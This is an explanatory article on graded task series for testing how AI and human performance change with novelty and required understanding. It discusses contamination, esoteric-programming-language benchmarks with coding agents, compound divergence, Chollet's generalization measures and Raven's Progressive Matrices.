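# Graded task series for measuring how AI capability changes with novelty and required understanding

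## What a graded task series measures

A graded task series is a set of tasks ordered so that each level is less familiar to the solver than the one before, or demands more understanding. Researchers give the same series to AI models and people and compare how each group's success rate changes from level to level. The method matters most for large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models now do well on many tests designed for people, and researchers disagree about what that success shows. Letter-string puzzles in invented alphabets form one series, and the three generations of ARC-AGI puzzles can serve as another.

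A *level* is one step of the series. It contains several items that should be equal on the property the series grades, usually novelty or required understanding. *Novelty* is how much a task differs from what the solver has met before, in training or in life. *Required understanding* is the rules, relations and concepts the solver must grasp to answer correctly without a shortcut.

### Why one score is not enough

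A model can score 80 percent on a mathematics test by working out the answers, but it could also get the same score because its training data contained the same questions or close copies of them. Researchers call this overlap *contamination*. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a contaminated test to an exam whose questions the student received beforehand.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes the extreme case of a lookup table that stores situations from a video game with the right action for each. Given a new situation, the table uses the action stored for the nearest one. With enough stored situations, it will play the game as well as anyone could want. It can handle only small variations on the situations it has stored, however much data is added.

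Deleting test questions from the training data only partly solves the problem, because standard filters miss questions with the same content but different wording. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that training models on such rewordings raised their scores even on other questions from the same benchmark that they had not trained on, but not on related benchmarks. A higher score on unseen questions can therefore reflect an improvement limited to that benchmark.

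An average also hides which items the model got right. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 79.8 percent on an American mathematics competition. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can use this figure to predict whether the model will answer a particular question correctly, even if they know the question is very easy or very hard.

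A graded series gives a score at each level instead of a single number. Chollet's lookup table would score well on levels close to its stored examples, but its score would drop sharply beyond them. A solver that works from the rules should keep scoring well for more levels, since the rules haven't changed. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports a similar drop on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where models do well compared with people on material similar to their training sets but decline quickly outside it.

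### Retrieval or general reasoning

Chollet concludes that skill at a known task doesn't show whether a system is intelligent. Developers can raise that skill as far as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data, and the system may gain nothing outside the task. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Inferring intelligence from skill is fairly safe with people, because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with some general capacity to learn. A machine may have acquired the same skill without such a capacity. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that this efficiency is everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one way in which intelligence shows itself.

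Others think broad training does produce general reasoning. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck's team at Microsoft had GPT-4 write code that draws a unicorn, heavily altered the code, removed the horn, and asked the model to put the horn back. It did, which required finding the head in the altered code. Eisenstein's *A test of artificial intelligence* reports that Bubeck saw "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objected that the experiments were not reproducible because it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had used or how OpenAI had trained it.

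The argument has continued with models stronger than GPT-4. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. Johnson explains in a University of California article about their work that they group the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation and basic literacy, then olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems, then revolutionary discoveries that few people ever make. They judge that the leading models have reached the first two tiers. But olympiad problems are a kind of task that developers know about in advance, so Chollet's objection applies fully to that evidence.

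Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, replies that the known mechanism for generating text explains these models' behaviour, so there is no need to assume they understand. On his view, a claim of general intelligence would require behaviour that the mechanism alone can't explain. It is hard to see how any test result could meet that demand, since the mechanism produces everything a model outputs.

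A graded series measures something narrower than either claim. The 2024 forum essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* defines general reasoning as careful step-by-step thinking plus the ability to apply it in novel situations, and a test can vary how much of each a task requires. Some of the essay's strongest evidence against the models of the day was that they failed almost completely at puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks once researchers disguised the wording. A correction added later that year says that OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on the puzzles, including the disguised ones, and that this should count significantly in favour of general reasoning.

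People also don't always pass where models fail. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on everyday questions about cause and effect. The people averaged 71 percent, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 87 percent. Minor changes in wording often caused errors in both people and models. In an older example from Chollet, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest. A drop in a model's score on unfamiliar tasks is therefore weak evidence that it is only retrieving answers, unless human scores on the same series are available for comparison.

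### From scores to a crossing point

*Performance* is the share of items a solver answers correctly under given conditions. *Ability* is a property that researchers infer from performance because they can't observe it directly. Here it means the level at which the solver succeeds half the time, following Zhou and colleagues. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts ability with a person's height, which anyone can check with a tape measure.

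The *human reference group* is the set of people whose results fix the human level. A description of the group should cover who they are and how they took the test. The *crossing point* is the level at which the model's performance drops below theirs. Suppose a model scores 95, 85, 50 and 20 percent on levels one to four, and the people score 90, 82, 74 and 60. The model's ability is level three, where it scores 50 percent. The crossing point is also level three, because the model outscores the people on the first two levels and then falls 24 points behind. The two coincide only because of the figures chosen for this example. Weaker human results would move the crossing point but not the model's ability.

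### Telling novelty from depth

Novelty and required understanding are easy to confuse because unfamiliar tasks are often hard too. The questions below separate the two.

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Which day comes after Tuesday? | Today is Tuesday. Which day will it be in 100 days? |
| New | On an island the days of the week are Dax, Wug, Fep, Lum, Zot, Kiv and Bem, in that order. Which day comes after Wug? | On the same island, today is Wug. Which day will it be in 100 days? |

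The 100-day questions also require understanding that the week is a cycle, so only the remainder after dividing by seven matters. Dividing 100 by seven leaves a remainder of 2, so the answer is Thursday, or Lum in the island version. The island questions change the names but not the reasoning. *MemoReason* (2026) does much the same on a larger scale, asking models questions about real, well-known entities and then the same questions about fictitious ones.

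If a series had only two levels, "Which day comes after Tuesday?" and the 100-day question on the island, a drop in a model's score between them could come from the odd names, the cyclic arithmetic, or the combination of the two. We couldn't tell which from the scores, because every item that was more novel also required more understanding.

*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) tested five models on evaluating logical expressions. The operators were either familiar ones, such as AND and OR, or ones with made-up names, such as QUEX and DREM, which each problem defined. Each expression had one to ten chained operations. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, got every single-operation item right with both kinds of operator, so those items alone would have hidden any difference between the two. On chains of eight operations, it scored 94.5 percent with the familiar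 operators and 66.5 percent with the new ones.

A series that went directly from single familiar operations to chains of eight new ones would have recorded a fall of 33.5 points and left the cause open. With all four combinations in hand, the sum is simple:

- length alone costs 100 − 94.5 = 5.5 points
- novelty alone costs 100 − 100 = 0 points
- the other 28 points appear only when the chain is long and the operator is new.

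The researchers also included a control operator, ZENT, which was the ordinary exclusive-or ("one or the other, but not both") under an invented name. Llama still scored 96 percent on ZENT chains of eight. The unfamiliar word therefore explains little of Llama's difficulty, which came mainly from the unfamiliar logic. GPT-4o and o3-mini had practically no gap between familiar and new operators on chains of that length, so the result applies to one ageing model and is a poor basis for claims about language models in general.

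Depth in this test means the number of steps, and a longer chain gives more chances for error without requiring any new idea. Zhou and colleagues call this amalgamation. Ten easy additions marked as a single item are harder to get right than one addition, but they require no more understanding of arithmetic. Rao and colleagues separated novelty from length, which is close to, but not the same as, separating novelty from required understanding.

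### The chain of inference

Getting from a curve to a claim about a model takes several assumptions. Psychologists who design tests for people have long thought along these lines. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes one influential account, due to Messick and later Kane, on which a test's validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a measurement to its interpretation. For a graded task series there are four links:

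1. The levels are in the right order. If they aren't, the shape of the curve has no bearing on novelty or understanding.
2. Nothing else changes along the levels. If something does, it may be what caused the fall.
3. People and models take comparable tests. If they don't, the crossing point may only reflect the difference in conditions.
4. The shortfall has one explanation. If several survive, the series has found a gap and left its cause unknown.

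Tasks ordered by difficulty for people may be in the wrong order for models. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on small chores that economists use to make experimental subjects work for their pay. Addition, which economists had classed as mentally demanding, was among the chores easiest to automate with a model. The models had trouble counting the zeros in a large grid, which was supposed to be undemanding. A series that placed counting at a lower level than addition would have the two in the wrong order for these models.

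Keeping everything else fixed is harder still. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that irrelevant factors can help a test-taker as well as hinder one, which makes them difficult to spot. In the disguised block puzzles of 2024, for example, the disguise was supposed to remove familiarity, but according to a footnote in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* it also produced phrases that are unnatural in English, such as one object "feasting" another. The heaviest disguise used random strings of characters, which most human readers could not have followed either.

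Chess allows a cleaner series because the rules are the same in every position. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses three levels of 500 positions each. The most familiar positions occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The middle ones come from playing ten random legal moves for each side, and the least familiar have the kings and other pieces placed at random. At the lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2, 8.2 and 51.6 percent of positions, from the most familiar level to the least, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2, 17.0 and 72.0 percent.

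The paper presents the illegal moves as its firmest evidence. That seems right, although a scattered board probably puts the king in check more often, which makes it harder to work out which moves are legal. The quality of the legal moves also fell, but the paper acknowledges that the levels differ in material and tactics as well as familiarity, so this result doesn't separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty. No human players took part, so the study shows how AI performance changes across the levels but can't identify a point where it crosses human performance.

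Even a well-ordered and well-controlled series can produce results with more than one explanation. Rao and colleagues found that a tight cap on answer length produced false collapses of 30 to 54 points, because problems with new operators needed more working, which the cap cut off. On one new operator, GPT-4o scored 36 percent with two operations and 98 percent with three. It is unlikely to have understood the operator in the longer problems but not in the shorter ones. It answered the two-operation problems in about five tokens (word fragments), but wrote out its working for those with three.

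The chess results have a similar complication. Pleiss and colleagues counted answers in faulty notation as illegal moves. Faulty notation appeared in 14.4 percent of Claude Opus's answers, close to half of those they scored as illegal. They then scored the move that each model had also given in a second notation, and the gradient remained.

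## How novelty is graded

### New to whom?

Whether a task is novel depends on who attempts it. A company's internal configuration language is routine for its own engineers but may be new to a model trained on public text. Most people have never seen Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight commands, but a large model has probably read a good deal of it because it has had an online following for decades. A series that put both languages at its "unfamiliar" level would be mixing a task that is unfamiliar to models with one that is unfamiliar only to people.

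Developers can prepare a system for any type of task they foresee, so Chollet separates tasks that are new to a system from tasks that are also new to its developers. He wants tests of intelligence to use the second kind.

To find out what is familiar to a person, a researcher can ask about their schooling and work. Doing the same for a model would require searching its training data, which the leading developers keep secret. Sharma and Chopra (2026) accept in *EsoLang-Bench* that any claim about what is unfamiliar to such a model has to rest on public proxies. Even a complete copy of the web text would leave out the later stages of training, in which models practise on tasks chosen by their developers. The methods of grading novelty differ mainly in what they use in place of the missing data.

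### Counting what is public

The easiest proxy for novelty is the amount of public material on a subject. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 short programming problems and gave them to models in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages. People invent esoteric languages as jokes or puzzles, and hardly anyone uses them for real work. A Brainfuck program moves a pointer along a tape of bytes. Befunge-98 programs run in four directions across a grid, and Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has functions but no variables. A Shakespeare program reads like a play whose characters hold numbers.

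Each language's unfamiliarity was graded by counting the repositories (project folders) tagged with its name on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2026. Python had 684,596 and JavaScript had 648,084. Brainfuck had 2,028, Whitespace had 125, Befunge-98 had 86, Unlambda had 25 and Shakespeare had 11.

One author also sorted the problems into four tiers of 20 by the depth of the algorithm, before running any model. An easy problem is to add two integers. One of the hardest is to find the last person left when people stand in a circle and every Kth person drops out. Every problem appears in every language, so the design can separate the effect of an unfamiliar language from that of a deeper algorithm, much as Rao and colleagues separated the effects of new operators and long chains.

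Each problem has six tests, and a program gets credit only if its output is exactly right on all six. This makes drops in score look steeper than they would with partial credit. If a model's programs passed each test 70 percent of the time, and failures were independent, they would pass all six only 0.7⁶ ≈ 12 percent of the time. Failures aren't independent in practice, because one bug often breaks several tests, but a program that mishandles only negative numbers still gets no credit.

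Five models were tested with the language's documentation in the prompt and no web access or other tools. Each response could be up to 32,000 tokens long. In some conditions, the models received error messages from an interpreter (the software that runs the program) and could revise their code up to five times.

GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. The best result in any esoteric language was 9 out of 80, or 11.2 percent, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 using the revision loop. No model solved a problem above the easiest tier in any of the five esoteric languages. Including three solved examples in the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Allowing eight attempts per problem instead of one raised GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98 from 5.0 to 8.8 percent.

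The kind of failure also changed between languages. Most Brainfuck programs were valid code that computed the wrong thing, while no Whitespace program was valid. In Whitespace, the models included English sentences and formatting marks even when their instructions were to output nothing visible.

The benchmark has no human baseline. One author wrote solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using only the documentation in the prompts and an interpreter. This shows that those problems can be solved from that material, at least by someone who can keep running the interpreter until the program works. Sharma and Chopra make no claim about how a typical programmer would do, so the benchmark has no crossing point.

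### The same problems with a computer to work on

A follow-up from the same research group got different results within months. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the problems to six coding agents, which are models running in software that lets them edit files and execute commands. The researchers dropped Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through the 80 problems of a language in one session, kept its files from problem to problem, and could run the interpreter without limit. It had three official submissions per problem, each of which still had to pass all six hidden tests to count as correct.

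GPT-5.4 solved 319 of 320 problems.

| Language | Tagged repositories | GPT-5.4, best result from prompting (of 80) | GPT-5.4 as an agent (of 80) | Mean of six agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 5 | 79 | 35% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 80 | 84% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 9 | 80 | 48% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1 | not run | not run |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2 | 80 | 48% |

The strongest agents mostly succeeded by avoiding writing directly in the strange language. Asked to add two integers in Brainfuck, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, and passed. When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, the number of Brainfuck problems Opus solved fell from 64 to 27, and the number GPT-5.4 solved fell from 79 to 29.

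Even 29 is far more than the 5 that GPT-5.4 managed from prompts, though Brainfuck was equally rare in both experiments. The repository count measures how rare the language is, but how new a task is to an agent also depends on what the agent can build from familiar parts, and this agent could use Python. The original 11.2 percent reflected a limit of the test conditions rather than of the model's ability to generalize.

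The agents in these runs used models from early 2026 or earlier. The best agent solved all but one problem, so stronger models have almost no room to show improvement on this set.

### Rare languages or merely hard ones

Brainfuck is both rarer than Python and much harder to use, so the benchmark changes novelty and difficulty together. Brainfuck has no variables or named functions, and each cell holds a number no larger than 255. Even a programmer with years of practice in it would find sorting a list laborious. The low scores might therefore be due to difficulty and have little to do with novelty.

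Sharma and Chopra half concede this. In describing the benchmark they give two reasons for its difficulty, scarce training data and deliberately exotic syntax, and call the exotic syntax the more important. In an appendix they argue for scarcity instead. Hardness alone, they reply, doesn't bring leading models down to single digits, and they offer four kinds of evidence:

- Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.
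- AI systems have contributed to open research problems. One found a way to multiply certain 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years.
- Models keep high accuracy in Rust and other mainstream languages that are less common than Python.
- On recognising convex functions, a model's score declines gradually as the functions become more deeply nested, from about 1.0 at depth 2 to about 0.2 at depth 100, with no sudden drop to zero.

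Most of this is unnecessary, because the Python scores already show that the problems are easy for these models. Olympiad medals don't show whether Brainfuck is hard to program in even for a solver who knows it well. Rust is the most relevant comparison, but it has variables, functions and ordinary numbers, which Brainfuck lacks.

The repository counts also fit the scarcity explanation badly. If scarcity drove the scores, languages with fewer repositories should score lower, but across the five esoteric languages the rank correlation between repository count and GPT-5.4's best prompting result is only 0.1. In the agent runs, Brainfuck, the most common of the languages, was the hardest on average. Sharma and Chopra class Befunge-98 with Brainfuck as relatively well supplied and Whitespace as scarcer, although Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98. Their grouping matches the type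 of error better than the repository counts.

The size of the gap also depends on what one counts. By tagged repositories, Brainfuck is about 340 times rarer than Python. Sharma and colleagues counted files by their extensions and found it roughly 100,000 times rarer. All five languages are rare by both methods, which supports two levels, familiar and unfamiliar, but not treating the languages as five steps of a scale.

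A better control would be a language as rare as Brainfuck but as convenient as Python. In *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, Wang, Amjith and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this by including Pyth, a terse relative of Python. They found that models given documentation and a few examples could write some correct code, though far less than in common languages. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples raised accuracy on Pyth from 16.7 to 30.8 percent, a much larger gain than in their own five languages. This suggests that resemblance to something familiar helps a good deal, which a count of repositories doesn't measure. Sharma and Chopra say that a firm causal claim would need an invented mini-language, with matched syntax and controlled exposure during training.

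### Distance from a known corpus

A few developers publish all of their models' pretraining data, which lets researchers measure novelty directly. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) does this for SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models.

Their method relies on embeddings. An embedding turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a text *y*, a training corpus *C* and an embedding φ, the definition is:

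novelty(*y*) = the smallest value of 1 − cos(φ(*y*), φ(*d*)) over all documents *d* in *C*

Suppose the three closest documents have cosine similarities of 0.91, 0.74 and 0.60 to the text. The novelty is 1 − 0.91 = 0.09. Only the nearest document counts, so a text with one close match in the corpus scores the same as a text with a million equally close matches.

Comparing every text with trillions of tokens would take too long, so the researchers first retrieve the 100 most similar passages and then rescore those more carefully, in chunks of 50 to 500 tokens. Raw similarity also varies with length and subject, so they divide it by the median similarity of comparable human writing. If a model's text scores 0.72 and the human median is 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.90, which means the text is less similar to the corpus than typical human writing is. SmolLM's calibrated score was about 1 when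 it continued a passage written by a person, and its text was closer to its training data when it wrote with no context.

An older approach looks for exact word sequences that also occur in the corpus. The measured overlap drops to zero on long passages, even those that paraphrase a training document, whereas embeddings detect the paraphrase.

Davydov and colleagues grade the novelty of what the model writes, but a graded series needs a grade for the task. One could apply their measure to the question instead of the answer, but closeness in meaning doesn't show whether two questions require the same reasoning. The island question about Dax and Wug would probably score as far from any text about calendars, even though the arithmetic is identical. If one crucial word in a well-known riddle were changed, the new version would score as very close to the original, but the remembered answer would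 be wrong. Nonsense also counts as highly novel, so the researchers kept only correct answers when they looked at mathematics and factual questions.

The method also needs the training corpus. The searchable version for these models takes up about 20 terabytes, and the models have at most 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Nobody outside the companies that build the leading models can apply the method to them.

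### Tasks written after the cutoff

Many developers announce a training cutoff date even when they keep the training data secret, and a question written after that date can't have been in the data. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and tags each with its release date, so researchers can limit a test to problems released after the model's cutoff.

This kind of novelty lasts only until models train on the problems. The sixth version of LiveCodeBench contains problems from May 2023 to April 2025, and Sharma and colleagues list scores on it for models released in 2026, which may have trained on all of these problems. Benchmark maintainers therefore have to keep writing new ones. Sharma and Chopra promise at least 40 new private problems every six months, beginning on 1 November 2026.

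A recent date is also weak evidence that a problem is unfamiliar. Last week's contest problem may combine the same techniques as hundreds of earlier ones, and the rewordings that Spiesberger and colleagues studied could have been written just as recently. Unlike the other methods, though, dating works for both the model and the human volunteers, since neither has seen a question written this morning. A recent date mostly rules out a remembered answer, so it is more useful for checking contamination than for ordering levels.

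### Controlled splits and compound divergence

Researchers who train a model themselves know exactly what is in its training data. They can split a dataset so that the test contains only pieces from the training data in new combinations. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2020) quantify how new the combinations are.

They call the basic pieces atoms and the combinations compounds. In the phrases "walk twice" and "jump thrice", the four words are atoms and the two phrases are compounds. If *p* is a compound's share of the training set and *q* its share of the test set, the compound divergence is:

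*D* = 1 − Σ *p*^0.1 × *q*^0.9, with the sum running over all compounds

A compound divergence of 0 means the compounds are distributed identically in the training and test sets, and a value of 1 means no compound occurs in both. Atom divergence uses a similar formula, with both exponents set to 0.5. A good split keeps atom divergence near 0 and makes compound divergence large, so that the test combines familiar words in unfamiliar ways.

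Suppose the test consists half of "walk thrice" and half of "jump twice". The table gives three possible training sets.

| Training set | walk twice | jump thrice | walk thrice | jump twice | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the test | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A little exposure | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% | 0.21 |
| No exposure | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

All three training sets use the four words equally often, so the atom divergence is zero for all three. In the middle row, the sum is 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 ≈ 0.79, which gives a compound divergence of 0.21. With both exponents set to 0.5, the divergence would have been 0.68. Keysers and colleagues chose unequal exponents because whether a learner has seen a combination at all matters much more than how often.

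They applied this method to a dataset of English questions that a system had to translate into database queries. Three types of neural network scored above 95 percent on random splits but averaged below 20 percent on the splits with the greatest compound divergence. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as divergence increased between these extremes.

Those networks date from 2020 and were trained only on the dataset. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) reached about 95 percent on the hard splits by prompting a large pretrained model to break each question into parts. This solved the splits but undermined the measurement, because a pretrained model has been trained on far more than the official training set. The divergence between the two halves of the dataset therefore no longer describes what is new to the model. The concern is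 stronger for current models, which may have been trained on the dataset itself.

Controlled splits still work when researchers do additional training themselves, as in the mathematics benchmark OMEGA. The splits also require a grammar that lists every atom and compound, which few natural tasks have. Researchers can't split a person's past experience into training and test sets, so a human volunteer will usually have already encountered both "walk twice" and "walk thrice".

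### Chollet's levels and his formula

Chollet's scale of generalization ranks systems by how far they can depart from what they know. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game is at the bottom, because it never meets anything uncertain. Local generalization means handling new examples of a known kind, such as new photographs for a program that tells cats from dogs. Broad generalization means handling situations that nobody planned for within a wide family of tasks, as a domestic robot would if it could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalization means handling tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before, and Chollet's example is humans.

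The scale is useful for describing roughly what kind of novelty a test involves, but it has no units. Two researchers could easily disagree about whether an unfamiliar programming language calls for local or broad generalization.

Chollet also proposes a quantity, which he calls generalization difficulty. In words, it is the share of the solution that the training situations leave unexplained. In symbols:

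*GD* = *H*(*S* | *T*) / *H*(*S*)

Here *S* is the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the test, and *T* is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. *H*(*S*) is the length of the shortest description of *S*. *H*(*S* | *T*) is the length still needed by someone who already has *T*. If *S* takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch and 200 bits given *T*, the generalization difficulty is 0.2. If *T* doesn't help, the difficulty is 1.

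Nobody can compute this exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general procedure can determine which of those will ever finish running. Compression software gives an upper limit on each length, but a ratio of two upper limits may be too high or too low. The formula also requires access to the training situations, so the secrecy problem applies here too.

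Because difficulty is a fraction, it can fall even as the amount a solver must invent rises. A task that requires 20 new bits out of 40 has a difficulty of 0.5, while one that requires 20,000 out of 100,000 has a difficulty of 0.2, although the solver has to invent a thousand times as much. The fraction tracks how far a solution departs from earlier ones, which is close to novelty, but it does not measure how much a solver must understand.

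### Moderate novelty and the distance of transfer

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. In *Problem Solving and Intelligence* (1974), Kjell Raaheim argued that intelligence matters most in partly familiar situations, because habit is enough in a wholly familiar one and the solver has nothing to work with in a wholly strange one. Robert Sternberg built on this idea in *Beyond IQ* (1985), making the ability to cope with relative novelty one part of his theory of intelligence. A task that is too novel doesn't measure this ability, so we learn nothing about a ten-year-old's intelligence from the child's failure at tensor calculus.

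In Python, the problems were too easy to separate the models. In the esoteric languages, every problem above the easiest tier was too hard to separate them when they worked from prompts alone. The difficulty was intermediate for the six agents, whose scores ranged from 11.3 to 99.7 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports in Python projects, the same agents scored within 6.6 points of one another. A series therefore needs several levels between complete success and complete failure, and those levels will shift as models improve.

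Sternberg also noticed that novelty can lie in understanding what a task asks or in carrying it out. For example, adding two integers in Brainfuck is trivial to understand, so nearly all of the novelty is in carrying it out.

The principle of moderate novelty assumes that the people tested have broadly similar backgrounds. This assumption is acceptable for pupils of the same age at similar schools, but it fails for comparisons between people and models, because a task that is moderately novel for one group may be routine for the other.

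Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, took apart the related idea of transfer, which means using something learned in one setting in another. Psychologists had argued for a century about whether "far" transfer happens, often while meaning different things by the word. Barnett and Ceci describe the distance between settings along six dimensions:

- knowledge domain, such as from biology to economics
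- physical setting, such as from a classroom to a beach
- time, from the same session to years later
- purpose, such as from schoolwork to play
- social setting, from working alone to working in a group
- modality, such as from a written test to carving wood.

Three other dimensions describe what transfers: the type of skill, the kind of improvement expected, and the demands on memory. Memory demands depend on whether the solver only has to carry out a skill, must also recognise that it applies, or must recall it unprompted.

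The distinction helps explain one of the odder results from the coding agents. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 written advice drawn mainly from Opus's successful sessions, including the advice to generate Brainfuck from Python. Sonnet solved 12 problems with or without the advice. When they added a small library of working helper code, with no solved problems in it, Sonnet solved 64. Its obstacle was evidently writing the code that the right approach required, rather than recognising the approach, since being told the approach made no difference.

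Some of the six dimensions barely apply to a language model. Moving a test from a classroom to a beach may affect a person, but it can't affect a model that receives the same text in both places. A year's delay matters a great deal to someone who learned a rule last summer, but not to a model whose parameters haven't changed. A comparison between people and a model can therefore change even when the questions stay the same. Researchers who describe a task as far from training should say on which dimension it is far.

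Some methods don't try to measure exposure. Zhou and colleagues have raters use a rubric to score how atypical a task looks, and counterfactual variants make a familiar task new by changing one convention. The comparison below covers methods that assign novelty a distance or a category.

| Method | What it needs | What it gives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of public material | A searchable public source | A ratio, such as 340 times rarer than Python | Difficulty of the medium, resemblance to familiar things, tools that get round the novelty |
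| Distance from a corpus | The full training corpus and an embedding | A distance from the nearest document | Sameness of reasoning beneath different wording |
| Writing after the cutoff | A reliable cutoff date and a supply of new tasks | Yes or no, for a limited time | New tasks of an old kind |
| Compound divergence | Control of training and a list of atoms and compounds | A number from 0 to 1 | Everything a pretrained model learned elsewhere |
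| Levels of generalization | Judgement about what the system and its builders foresaw | A category | Differences within a category |
| Generalization difficulty | The training situations and two shortest programs | A fraction that nobody can compute exactly | The absolute amount a solver must invent |
| Transfer dimensions | A description of how and where the solver learned | A profile along several dimensions | A single order for the levels |

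## How required understanding is graded

Researchers can only infer understanding from answers, so designers grade the task instead of the solver. They order the levels by what anyone would need to understand to answer correctly. The table shows four ways of doing this, with an easy and a demanding item for each.

| What the designer grades | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Number and kind of rules to find | Each row of a grid shows one square, then two, then three. | Four rules apply at once, and the solver must first work out which shapes each one governs. |
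| Shortest efficient explanation | Continue a, d, g, j, m, p, s, v. | Continue b, z, d, y, f, x, h, w. |
| Step beyond a known method | Count rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practising on eight-sided ones. | Solve a counting problem on which the practised method becomes hopelessly long. |
| Consistency across uses of a concept | Define a slant rhyme (a near-rhyme, such as "worm" and "swarm"). | Recognise slant rhymes, write new ones and repair broken ones. |

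Zhou and colleagues do something different again, with a rubric for scoring how much each question demands.

### Counting the rules

John C. Raven devised his Progressive Matrices in the 1930s to measure what Kunda (2016), in *Error patterns on the Ravens Standard Progressive Matrices test*, describes as the ability to extract and understand information from a complex situation. In the version for able adults, each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom right one missing, and the solver picks the missing figure from eight candidates. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, found that five kinds of rule cover nearly all of these puzzles:

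- **Constant in a row:** a feature stays the same across a row and changes from row to row.
- **Progression:** a quantity rises or falls in steps, such as one, two and three squares.
- **Addition or subtraction:** the third figure is the first two put together, or the first with the second taken away.
- **Three values:** every row contains, say, a diamond, a triangle and a square in some order.
- **Two values:** a feature appears in two of a row's three cells and is missing from the other.

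Even one of the easiest puzzles combines three rules. Every row has a diamond, a triangle and a square. Every row also has dark, striped and clear lines, and all the lines in a row run in the same direction. Several wrong answers fit only some of these rules, so a solver who stops early will find an answer that looks right.

Twelve students solved 34 puzzles while a camera tracked their eyes. They found the rules one at a time by repeatedly comparing neighbouring figures. The number of rules in a puzzle, not counting those that keep a feature the same, accounted for 57 percent of the variance in error rates between puzzles.

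Some of the rest comes from working out what the rules apply to. In one puzzle with rectangles, curves and straight lines, the solver has to sort the figures by direction, although the natural guess is that each shape follows its own rule. The horizontal figures follow one rule about number and another about shape, and so do the vertical ones. Seeing that direction matters is arguably the hardest thing to understand in the puzzle, but a count of rules doesn't include it.

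Raven ranked his problem types by intuition and clinical experience. Later editions of his test order the puzzles by how often 2,256 British adults got them wrong. That order works well for testing people, but it doesn't explain why a later puzzle should require more understanding. When puzzles are graded by the number of rules they involve, it is at least clear what increases from one level to the next.

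This method treats finding the rules as the evidence of understanding. But even among people, a score may not show how many rules someone found. Fox (2013) reports that, at equal scores on Raven's test, people born around 1940 had inferred more rules than people born around 1990. If two generations can differ this way at equal scores, a person and a model could easily differ more.

### Why more steps are not more understanding

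Carpenter and colleagues argued that extra rules mainly make it harder for people to keep track of what they are doing. They tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They first taught 45 students the full strategy, which is to free the largest disk by moving the smaller stack above it out of the way, and to move that stack using the same method.

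The students had almost nothing left to discover about the Tower of Hanoi, yet their errors on it correlated at 0.77 with their errors on Raven's test. That is about as strong as the correlation between two sittings of Raven's test.

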